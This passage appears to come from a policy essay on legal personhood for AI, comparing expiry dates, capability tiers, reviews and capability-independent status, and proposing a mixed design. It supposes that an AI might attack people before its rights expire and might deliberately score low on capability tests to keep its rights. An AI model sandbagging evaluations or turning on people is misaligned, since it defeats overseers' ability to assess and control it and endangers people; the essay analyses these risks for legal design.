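| Fixed status equal to a human's | Suits the AI, apart from copying | Becomes outdated, but legislators have time to amend it | Becomes outdated before they can act | Low, unless the AI deserves more than a human |
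| Tiers based on ability | Only one tier matters | Rights and duties change as ability rises | AI may skip tiers before anyone has tested it | It may lose protection after a wrong classification |
| Review at capability thresholds | Few reviews | Works well if the tests are reliable | AI may pass the next threshold during the review | Its rights are uncertain at every review |
| Expiry dates | Repeated renewals with little to decide | Each renewal can use new evidence | Most of the term may come after the change | It may lose everything because legislators fail to act |
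| Status that ignores capability | Suits the AI | Still suits it | Protections still suit it, but nothing limits its power | Low if people recognise its claims, severe if they don't |

The main problem with expiry dates is that AI could improve long before they arrive. The Regulatory Review's article recommended a ten-year limit for laws that deny AI personality, and a legislature might choose the same term for a law that grants it. Chan and colleagues calculated that fully automated research would become ten times faster within about 17 months. If full automation began on the day the law took effect, the law would still have more than eight years to run when research reached that speed.

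Expiry dates would also weaken the case for peaceful trade. In Salib and Goldstein's model, cooperation holds only if there is no fixed last round. If the AI knows its rights end on a certain day, it gains nothing by cooperating on that day and may attack before then. People who expect this have a reason to attack even earlier. The law would reduce this risk if it renewed the rights automatically unless a review found a specific danger.

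Tiers of status and status reviews depend on measuring an AI's ability, which is already difficult. An AI that could lose rights by scoring too high would also have a reason to do badly on the tests. Legislators could instead base changes in status on the number of copies of an AI, the computing power they use or the value of what they own. These can also be hidden, but inspectors can count chips and audit accounts without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

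A status that doesn't depend on capability avoids these tests, but it requires a test for consciousness, and nobody has one. It is also hard to defend for every right the status includes, because an AI that can copy itself could multiply its votes, and one that works much faster than people could use an unlimited right to own property to accumulate far more than they can.

The best design is therefore probably a mixture. Each conscious copy would have permanent protection from suffering, whatever its ability. The copies would jointly hold property and contract rights and share liability for the harm any of them caused. Those rights would come up for review when the number of copies or their wealth passed a set limit. A successor would take over debts along with any assets it received, but would need its own assessment for everything else.

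Under this mixture, AI would have only what Brakel calls "thin" personality, without the vote or other political rights. Withholding these rights could be unjust to an AI that was a person's moral equal, which might live for a long time under laws it had no part in making. If AI stayed at human level and copying remained under control, the case for giving it a vote would grow stronger every year. A country might find it much harder to take the vote away than to grant it later.
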